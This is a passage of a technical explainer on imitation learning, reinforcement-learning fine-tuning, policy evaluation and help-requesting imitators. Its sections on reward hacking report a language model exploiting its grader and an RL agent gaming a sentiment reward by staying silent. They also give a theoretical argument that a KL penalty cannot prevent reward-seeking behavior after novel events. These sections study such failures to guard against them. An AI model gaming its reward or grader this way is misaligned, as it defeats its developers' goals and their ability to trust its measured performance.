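DAgger reduced the cost of the full-information copy by 8.5%, but training took 13.5 hours instead of half an hour. It improved the other copies by less than 1%.

The programs don't need to find the best possible plan. The researchers had the two-stage program stop once its plan was provably within a given percentage of the best one. With DAgger and 30 futures, loosening the limit from 1% to 2% cut the training time from 99.4 hours to 45.2 and raised the copy's cost only from 1,670.8 to 1,674.2. At 10%, training took 26.0 hours and the cost rose to 1,715.8.

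The trained network makes a decision in milliseconds. The two-stage program took roughly 11 seconds of computing per call, or about 31 hours to finish the test with ten sessions running at once.

All the demonstrators were programs, so the results don't show how well a copy of a human receptionist would do. Planning ahead is also unusually valuable when urgent patients call late, and the two-stage program had accurate information about the pattern of calls. But programs have a clear advantage over old records because the engineer can generate new demonstrations within days if the pattern changes, while a hospital has to wait for its doctors to make new decisions.

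### Before the policy advises or decides

A policy that predicts what competent colleagues would do can be useful as an adviser, for example by drawing attention to an unusual dose. A policy that makes the decision itself also needs evidence that its choices lead to good results, and agreement with the record can't provide that. For either use, the engineer and the people responsible for the work should first answer these questions:

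- Did a person choose every action in the data, or are some of them just changes in the patient's condition?
- Did the person have each input at the time? A diagnosis that someone entered at discharge will make predictions about the first day look better than they are.
- How often did people choose each option in similar cases?
- Does the policy predict the most recent year as well as earlier ones? If not, the engineer should look for a new guideline, drug or rule.
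- Does it do better than a trivial rule, such as leaving every setting unchanged?
- Whose aims does it copy? A clinic that refuses routine patients to keep appointments free for urgent ones may be a poor model for a clinic that has few urgent patients.
- Will its own advice end up in the data? Once doctors follow the policy, new records partly contain its choices, and retraining on them can reinforce its mistakes. The record should therefore include what the policy recommended and whether the doctor had already decided.

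## Using rewards to do better than the demonstrator

Imitation is better as a starting point than as the whole method when a policy can practice a task many times and success is easy to judge. For example, a robot can fold the same shirt hundreds of times, and anyone watching can tell whether it succeeded, whereas a hospital can't let a policy practice on patients.

Practice helps most when the machine could do the task better than the demonstrator. The person may lack skill or speed, or may be using a joystick that moves a robot arm in only one direction at a time. A clone reproduces these limits. To go beyond them, the engineer needs a measure of success, such as coins collected, seconds taken or collisions avoided. The engineer can also use a reward inferred from rankings of demonstrations. If the measure is poor, optimizing it can give a worse policy than copying.

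### Clone, act, score, update

The standard procedure begins with behavior cloning. The clone then attempts the task, usually in a simulator, and each attempt receives a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely, while keeping the policy close to the clone. The cycle then repeats with the new policy.

A common form of the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

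where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the clone. The first part is the expected return. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for departing from the clone's action probabilities, and $\beta$ sets its size. In each state, the charge is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

A policy with the same probabilities as the clone receives no penalty. If the policy always takes an action to which the clone gives probability 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 nats, and if the clone gives that action probability 0.01, the penalty is 4.6 nats. The penalty is infinite if the policy takes an action to which the clone gives probability zero.

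The best policy under this kind of penalty has a well-known form, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, give as

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage, which is how much better action $a$ is than what the clone does on average in that state. Suppose a cloned robot grasps a cup slowly 90% of the time and quickly 10% of the time. The quick grasp saves two seconds, and each second subtracts 1 point from the reward. The best policy uses the quick grasp 14% of the time with $\beta=5$, 45% with $\beta=1$, and 86% with $\beta=0.5$.

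Many engineers use an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version. This limit is separate from the KL penalty and doesn't prevent many small updates from taking the policy far from the clone.

### Collecting coins

*Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance* (Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues, 2022) compared clones with the people they copied. Five people explored a virtual field, 160 meters on each side, to collect as many of its 325 coins as they could in eight minutes. About two-thirds of the coins lay in four clusters. The players had practiced the day before, and in 50 recorded runs they collected an average of 244 coins.

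The researchers trained a separate clone on each run. Each clone's input was its position, whether a coin was within 8 meters, and the direction of the nearest one. None of the clones matched the people. The researchers then trained each clone with PPO for 10 million steps, giving it a reward of 1 for each coin. The resulting policies beat the human average in 39 of 50 cases and the run they had copied in 31. PPO without cloning fell far short in the same number of steps. Giammarino and colleagues attribute this mainly to exploration, since the clones had already learned to search the field as people do.

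However, in 10% of the human runs, the player collected more than 85% of the coins, which no trained policy did. The 50 runs came from only five people, so they are not 50 independent comparisons.

Rewards did not make up for missing information. Without the two inputs about nearby coins, PPO could no longer improve the clones. The choice of algorithm also mattered, as two algorithms that reuse experience from older versions of the policy learned erratically and often lost the skills the clone had started with.

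In a final test, the researchers moved the coins and gave every policy 2 million more steps of practice. Of the policies that had already practiced on the old layout, 92% collected more than 80% of the coins, compared with 18% of those that started as plain clones.

### Learning from a robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied the idea to real robots with π\*0.6 in November 2025. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements in chunks, at 50 commands a second. Its training method, RECAP, combines human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from an operator who takes over when an attempt goes wrong, as in HG-DAgger.

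Amin and colleagues use more than corrections because taking over from the robot disrupts the task, and even expert operators can't do it consistently. Corrections help with large mistakes but do little for finer points such as speed, which the robot has to improve through practice.

RECAP learns from good and bad actions together through advantage conditioning, which gives the policy an extra input describing how good each recorded action was. It works as follows:

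1. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step before the end costs 1 point, and failure costs a large additional amount. The return of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps it took.
2. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the return from any point in an attempt to its end.
3. The computer estimates the advantage of each recorded action from what happened over the next 50 steps, or one second:
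$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$
4. If the advantage is above a threshold, the action gets the label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it gets "Advantage: negative". The engineers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts is positive. Human corrections always count as positive.
5. The policy trains on all the data by imitation, with the label as part of its input. The computer leaves out the label 30% of the time, so the policy also learns to act without it.
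6. When the robot works, its input always includes "Advantage: positive".

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt needs 3,000 more steps. If it predicts 2,900 a second later, the robot has used 50 steps to make 100 steps of progress, and the advantage is $-50-2{,}900+3{,}000=50$. If the robot instead crumples a sleeve and the prediction rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250.

The label changes how often the policy chooses each action. Suppose that in similar situations the robot folded quickly 250 times and slowly 750 times, and that 200 actions of each kind were labeled positive. Quick folds make up a quarter of all the data but half of the positive data, so a policy that has learned these frequencies folds quickly half the time when given the "positive" label. It still chooses among actions in the data, so it stays fairly close to earlier behavior without a separate KL penalty.

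After each round of attempts, the engineers retrain both networks on all the data for that task. They start from the original pre-trained versions each time, which helps prevent the networks from drifting over several rounds.

The table compares the final policies with the same model after training only on demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Effect of practice |
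|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Throughput doubled |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, where the test used button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round, then rose. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

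Much of the gain came from advantage conditioning. On the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues used the same data to train policies with PPO and with a method that copies high-advantage actions more strongly. Both methods had far lower throughput than RECAP and had difficulty improving on the policy trained from demonstrations.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position from which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues describe this as learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test, so it isn't clear how much the robot learned on its own.

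None of these comparisons shows that the robot outperformed the people who taught it. On T-shirts and shorts, it approached the expert operator's speed, so useful corrections were hard to give. The method finds new solutions only through human corrections and chance variation in the policy's actions, so it may never find a much better technique. People still have to judge each attempt and reset the scene.

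### When the controls hold the demonstrator back

A skilled demonstrator may perform badly only because of the equipment. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied people who controlled a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time. The arm can move along all its axes at once, but a policy cloned from their demonstrations repeats the slow, separate movements.

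The method learns from the demonstrated states and ignores the actions. A network $f$ estimates how close each state is to the goal. It is trained to output $\delta^n$ for a state $n$ steps before the end of a demonstration, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. The reward for each step is the increase in this estimate, $f(s_{t+1})-f(s_t)$, and PPO trains the policy on this reward.

An earlier version of this idea gave every state outside the demonstrations a target of zero, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead fill in the values between familiar states. Suppose the robot leaves a state that is 40 steps from the goal in the demonstrations and, six steps later, reaches one that is 10 steps from it. Halfway along this shortcut, the target is $\delta^{25}$, because 25 is midway between 40 and 10. The method does this only when the network's estimates at both ends have low uncertainty,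 which it measures by repeating each estimate with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much the results vary.

The researchers trained the policy in simulation and then ran it on a real arm, which picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for the clone. In a simulated maze, where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, the new policy always reached the goal, while the clone did so 12% of the time. Most of the speed in the maze came from rewarding progress, as the earlier version already averaged 113 steps and filling in the values reduced this to 100.

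The method needs a clear goal state, so it suits picking up a cup better than keeping a car in its lane. It also assumes the controls made the demonstrator slow. If the cup was full and the person was trying not to spill it, a reward for reaching the goal quickly would remove that care too.

### Rewards in driving

In ordinary traffic, human drivers provide plenty of good examples, but they provide few of near-collisions. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with rewards at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their objective was

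$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $D$ is the human driving data, $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Unlike the KL penalty, the imitation term applies only to recorded situations. In unfamiliar ones, the policy learns mostly from the reward, which penalized the car for coming within 1 meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. Imitation had to supply the rest of good driving.

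The researchers trained each method on the 10% of recorded scenes most likely to cause trouble. The table shows how often the car collided or left the road in ten-second tests, and how far it drove compared with the human driver. MGAIL is related to GAIL.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes (%) | Failures, all scenes (%) | Distance compared with human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98 |
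| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.45 | 97 |
| Rewards only | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71 |
| Imitation and rewards | 2.59 | 2.81 | 88 |

On the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL and 55% fewer than cloning, but MGAIL did slightly better across all scenes. The combination drove shorter distances, although adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without greatly affecting safety.

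The other vehicles in these tests replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In a sample of 40 failures of the combined policy, 15 occurred because it had departed from the recorded drive and another vehicle ran into it. Some of these collisions might not have happened in real traffic.

Waymo has since moved to simulations in which other vehicles respond. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in simulation, where a separate model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. The company warns in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that without a strong Critic, the driving model risks being left to evaluate itself. Another system in the car checks each planned path. Waymo once relied heavily on human driving data, but its cars have now driven far more miles autonomously than people have driven for training.

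In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) report more recent results from a public simulator. Their cloned model completed none of 36 long, difficult routes. They then froze it and used PPO to train a small policy that makes limited corrections to its planned path and speed. The combined system completed 25% of the routes, and its overall driving score rose from 18.4 to 39.9. On a benchmark of short routes, a similar system completed 68.2%, barely more than the 67.3% for an earlier cloned model of the same type. Practice may matter more on long routes because small errors have more time to build up.

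The training took 100 million steps and about six days, with 64 simulators running at once. Each step needs new camera images, which take a lot of computation to produce. *OPTED* (2026) reduces this computation by using DAgger-style supervision instead of reinforcement learning.

### When the reward is wrong

A policy can earn a high reward without doing what the engineer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In Lu and colleagues' study, the reward penalized collisions and leaving the road but did not reward progress, and the policy trained on rewards alone drove only 71% as far as the human drivers. Rewards can also have errors that are harder to notice, and a stronger optimizer is more likely to exploit them.

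The KL penalty often helps. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained language models on a learned reward that overrated some unfamiliar answers, and the model with a KL penalty did much better than the one without. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent language-model training omits the penalty.

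Strengthening the penalty also limits what the policy can learn, including how far it can improve on the demonstrator. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained without a penalty learned to exploit its grader, and its rate of reward hacking reached 49.8%. A strong KL penalty suppressed the hacking but kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the model's starting level, so most of the benefit of training disappeared. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that when the best policy is far from the reference policy, often no penalty setting both prevents hacking and allows the full improvement.

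### Why a penalty may not keep the policy human

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a more basic weakness. The penalty keeps the policy close to the clone, which is only an estimate of the person.

Suppose a driver would never drive on the sidewalk, but the clone gives doing so a probability of 0.001. This hardly affects the clone's accuracy. A new policy could drive on the sidewalk in one decision out of a thousand without penalty, since it would match the clone exactly. If the penalty used the driver's true probabilities instead, it would be infinite.

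New situations make this worse. More data can push the probability of a bad action toward zero on familiar roads, but a careful imitator can't rule out as much on a flooded road that no demonstration covers. If it gives a dangerous action a probability of 0.05, a policy that always takes that action diverges from the imitator by only 3.0 nats, compared with 9.2 if the probability were 0.0001.

Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the human's actions and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. Take any program that predicts the human well, and change it so that it behaves as before until some new event, $E$, and then pursues the reward. The changed program is longer by about

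$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d$$

bits. Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something, $U$ is the reward being maximized, and $d$ is a small constant. The remaining term is the information needed to set a target return, $v$, where $\xi$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far.

Until $E$ happens, the original and changed programs make identical predictions, so data from before $E$ cannot distinguish them. The imitator must therefore keep giving the changed program at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. An optimizer can adopt the reward-seeking behavior with a total divergence from the imitator of about $\Delta$ bits, however safely the human behaved. If $\Delta$ were 20, the total would be 13.9 nats, or 0.00014 nats per decision over 100,000 later decisions, so a limit on the average divergence per decision would hardly restrict the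 policy.

More training data helps very slowly. Simple new events become rarer as more of them happen, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem guarantees that a high-reward policy with a small penalty exists, but not that training will find it. Real neural networks are also not ideal Bayesian imitators. To test whether the argument matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model from Mistral AI, played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, and its KL divergence from the reference policy could total at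 most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of the 20 nats at the start, because once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral predicted more silence. The agent also stopped leaving blank lines, which made room for more empty replies in the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved toward silence but stayed silent less reliably. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, chose Mixtral's original teaching over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

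A penalty of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than its penalty indicated. Lengthening the conversation without raising the total budget did not make silence less common, so the total penalty is more informative here than the average per word.

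The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an optimizer can produce simple behavior that people would rarely show while departing only slightly from the imitator's policy. It did not test what happens after an unprecedented event or confirm the theory's claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment used one small task with a crude reward, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to get much reward.

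A different measure of distance would not necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues show that with total variation, even a perfect copy of the person is not enough, because only actions that maximize the flawed reward become more likely. They propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the clone with an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, which the next section covers.

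## Testing the policy and making it ask for help

Before a policy works with little supervision, engineers need to know how often it fails and whether it can tell when a person should take over. They can test it in stages, starting with the cheapest and safest:

1. Measure its prediction error on whole demonstrations held back from training. This exposes broken training runs within minutes.
2. Run it in a simulator for the full length of the task, from ordinary starting conditions.
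3. Start it off course, for example with the car half a meter from the middle of the lane or the camera image darker than usual. Increase the disturbance until the policy no longer recovers.
4. Stage rare and dangerous cases, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck or a camera failing in a bend.
5. Let it do the real task while a person stands ready to take over, and record every takeover and the reason for it.

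Measuring prediction error is an open-loop test, because the policy's outputs don't affect its next input. The other stages are closed-loop tests, in which the policy acts and must then respond to the situations its actions produce.

### Why prediction error cannot replace running the policy

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured the prediction error of 82 trained networks on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared it with the results of 930 real runs. The task was to pick up a green ball with an inexpensive robot arm and drop it in a basket. A diffusion policy had the lowest prediction error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position.

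Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the human operator always started moving. Their closest match to it is the short wait before the operator's first movement, where the recorded action is to stay still, so a policy that never moves predicts it perfectly. When Cowling removed the wait from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. The dim light in the test room also contributed to the failure. With the original policies, the arm started in 2 of 50 runs in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light.

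The diffusion policy's error was low partly because Cowling scored only its next 24 actions, compared with 100 for one of its rivals, and errors grow further into the future. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared more fairly because both were scored over 50 actions. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%. Among runs in which the arm moved at all, the success rates were 71% and 73%. Prediction error was therefore a reasonable guide to how well the policies performed once the arm was moving, but not to whether it would move.

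Held-out data is still useful for deciding when to stop training, provided the engineer measures the error of the actions and not the training loss. For the diffusion policies and SmolVLA, the held-out loss rose two- to fivefold during training while the error of their actions stayed level or fell, by as much as 29%. Stopping when the loss began to rise would have ended training far too early. (All of this comes from one task on one arm.)

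The same problem occurs in driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) reported in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. The earlier experiment in which a car's history improved prediction but worsened driving is another example. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) give two reasons for this mismatch besides compounding error. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so averaging the error over it hides what happens in emergencies. Distance from the recorded path is also a crude measure, because two paths can be equally far from it even when one is safe and the other hits a car in the next lane.

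Some open-loop scores predict driving quality better than others. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected other researchers' published results for systems tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Across seven systems, distance from the recorded path had no clear relationship with driving quality in a simulator (the rank correlation was −0.36, which could easily be due to chance). A score that rewards progress and penalizes collisions and leaving the road had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving quality in the simulator across eight systems. Even so, SafeDrive, a very cautious system, came third on that score but fifth in the simulator, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

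An open-loop test also gives the policy as long as it needs to compute. Gao and colleagues describe a robot policy whose developers stored its parameters at lower precision to save memory. In real runs, the original succeeded 71.3% of the time and the 4-bit version 71.9%, but the 8-bit version succeeded only 58.1% of the time. The developers attribute the drop to slower computation, which changed how the robot interacted with its surroundings. With 80 runs of each version, chance could explain some of the drop.

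### How little a few runs prove

Suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 runs. Its observed success rate is 90%, but the true rate could be quite different. *LLMs as MDP Designers* uses a standard formula, the Wilson interval, to calculate the range. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent runs, with $\hat{p} = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

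The table applies it to policies that all succeed 90% of the time.

| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Comparing two policies takes even more runs. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy made a pancake in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, which still leaves an 11% chance that the second policy is better. Gao and colleagues calculate that an engineer needs about 356 runs of each policy to reliably distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 70%.

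Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 4.9% when $p$ is 1%, so 300 clean runs barely rule out a failure rate that high. In general, $n$ clean runs rule out failure rates above about $3/n$, so showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 clean runs.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble the policy's future work. A hundred runs with one unfamiliar cup measure how well the policy handles that cup, not unfamiliar cups in general. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for claims about new objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of runs. Chance in training also affects the results. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The four networks'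 prediction errors differed by about 1%, but the arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of each network's ten runs, respectively. An engineer comparing training methods therefore has to train with each one several times.

Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of runs needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which graded scores established a difference in 18 runs, compared with 80 for pass-or-fail scores. Simulation can also help, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real runs with many simulated ones. One approach is to repeat some of the simulated runs on the real robot and measure the difference in success rate. If the policy succeeds in 85% of 2,000 simulated runs, but its success rate is 10 percentage points lower on the real robot in 50 matched cases, the corrected estimate is 75%. Having only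 50 matched pairs still limits the precision of that estimate.

Simulation is most useful for rare cases. Suppose 1% of drives include an icy bend, and the policy crashes on a fifth of those bends. An engineer who tests the policy on 300 ordinary drives has a 55% chance of seeing no such crash. If the engineer instead simulated 300 icy bends, they would expect about 60.

### What to compare besides the average

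The average return should appear next to a measure of the worst runs, such as CVaR. Counting each kind of failure separately also helps. Cowling recommends reporting how often the arm never starts and how often it succeeds once it has started, because failing to start and failing after starting need different remedies.

An average can also hide harm to a particular group. Suppose a policy that schedules appointments makes a suitable choice for 97% of patients who speak the clinic's main language and 77% of those who don't. If the second group makes up a tenth of patients, the overall rate is 95%. A test with 200 randomly chosen patients would include only about 20 from this group, too few for a precise estimate, so the engineer should deliberately add more patients from it.

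The engineer should then compare the policy's mistakes with any shared habits found in an audit of the demonstrators. A mistake that matches one of these habits probably came from the demonstrations. A mistake no person would make, such as never moving the arm, suggests a problem with the training method or the inputs, or an unfamiliar situation. Such mistakes are also harder for a supervisor to anticipate.

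### Calling for help when policies disagree

People can't supervise every robot constantly, so engineers want policies that call for help when they need it. A common trigger is disagreement among several networks, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. On a familiar stretch of road, five networks might steer 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees. In a place the demonstrations hardly cover, the data barely constrains their outputs, and they might steer −6, −2, 0, 3 and 8 degrees. HG-DAgger uses this kind of disagreement to estimate where its policy is unsafe, with a threshold based on the moments when the driver took over.

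Disagreement can also improve open-loop tests. Aich and colleagues gave more weight to prediction errors when a driving model was uncertain. Across 82 variants of a model, the weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with driving quality, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they measured uncertainty with several separately trained networks.

But familiar situations can be difficult too. A robot threading a ring over a peg may have seen the final approach in every demonstration and still fail there, because that step allows so little error. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines disagreement with an estimate of risk, which is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task (with later success counting for slightly less). The robot calls for help if either measure exceeds its threshold. The engineer chooses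 a budget, such as asking at 1% of steps, and the computer sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it. The person hands back control once the robot's proposed actions agree with the person's and the risk is low.

On a simulated version of the ring task, all the methods began with 30 demonstrations. After training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 73 of 100 runs without help, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behavior cloning with a similar amount of human data. Removing either trigger lowered ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. With a person available to help, the full version succeeded in all 20 runs, but the person carried out about a fifth of the actions. A success rate with help is therefore hard to interpret unless the engineer also reports how much help the policy received.

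Hoque and colleagues also had ten people each supervise three simulated robots at once. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though people played a memory game while using ThriftyDAgger and watched the robots continuously while using HG-DAgger.

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. If every network has learned to keep the arm still, their outputs will agree even when the arm should be moving. The person also needs time to respond. A robot arm can usually stop and wait, but a car at 20 meters per second travels 100 meters while a driver spends five seconds working out what is wrong. A driving policy therefore needs a safe way to slow down or stop without help.

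### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A separate detector can check camera images for failures without using any information about the policy. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) present one such detector, FIDeL, in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*. FIDeL learns what normal work looks like from a few dozen successful demonstrations and needs no recordings of failures.

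FIDeL divides each image into patches and uses an existing vision network to turn every patch into a list of numbers. It stores the average and spread of these numbers at each moment of the task, calculated from half of the demonstrations. While the robot works, FIDeL finds the stored moment that best matches the current image, so it doesn't matter if the robot is faster or slower than the person. It uses the remaining mismatch as the anomaly score.

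The engineer uses the other demonstrations to set the alarm threshold with a method called conformal prediction. In a simple version, the engineer records the highest score in each of 99 normal runs and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of these scores. If a new normal run is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it sets off a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any failures. The limit on false alarms also requires new normal runs to resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and a robot's successful runs may look different from a person's demonstrations. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a detector for surgical robots whose threshold is set using successful runs.

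Many unusual events are harmless, such as someone walking past in the background, so FIDeL uses a vision-language model to check whether an anomaly is a failure. When the score exceeds the threshold, FIDeL sends the model the current image, a matching image from a demonstration, a map of the suspicious areas and a description of the task.

Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on BotFails, a new dataset of ten tasks that include making coffee, sorting screws and soldering. A person controlled the robot in the recordings, which include both failures and harmless oddities. FIDeL gave an abnormal image a higher score than a normal one in 70.5% of comparisons, while the best earlier method did so in 65.2% and guessing would give 50%. On soldering runs by a trained policy, the figures were 86.7% for FIDeL and 82.6% for the best earlier method.

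With the vision-language model included, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of the images that showed failures and correctly passed 74.8% of the others. At those rates, if 1% of images show a failure, there would be about 29 false alarms for every real one. Raising an alarm only after several flagged images in a row would probably reduce the number of false alarms. The vision-language model, Qwen 2.5, is old, and a newer one may judge better. FIDeL has more trouble with mistakes of order, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence, because each image can look normal by itself.

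### An imitator that asks with the leftover probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for which they could prove limits on how often it asks and how far it departs from the person. This is the kind of imitator that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later proposed to use in place of the clone in a KL penalty. At each step, it works as follows:

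1. It starts with a list of candidate policies that might describe the person, each with a weight. The weights sum to 1.
2. Whenever the person chooses an action, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the candidates that thought this action likely.
3. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that candidate and all those above it.
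4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it.
5. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose four candidates for a driver at a yellow light have weights of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The third candidate would need a weight of at least 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 to stay, so only the top two remain.

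| Action | Top candidate | Next candidate | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Keep the same speed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Speed up | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask the driver | – | – | 0.10 |

The imitator never speeds up on its own, because one plausible model of the driver rules it out. As the driver answers more requests for help, the remaining models make more similar predictions, and the leftover probability, which goes to asking for help, shrinks.

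If the driver's true policy is among the remaining candidates, the imitator can't give an action a higher probability than the driver would. Asking for help adds at most the driver's probability of that action times the chance of asking, $\theta$. So the action's total probability is at most $1+\theta$ times what it would be with the driver in control. If the imitator asks 1% of the time over 100 decisions, no sequence of events is more than $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as with the driver in control.

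Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy always stays among the remaining candidates with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in 100 million, this is 99%. They also prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, the chance of asking must fall toward zero, although the imitator may never stop asking completely. Finally, they prove that events the person would almost never cause remain unlikely. Unlike earlier theory, none of this requires the task to restart after a mistake.

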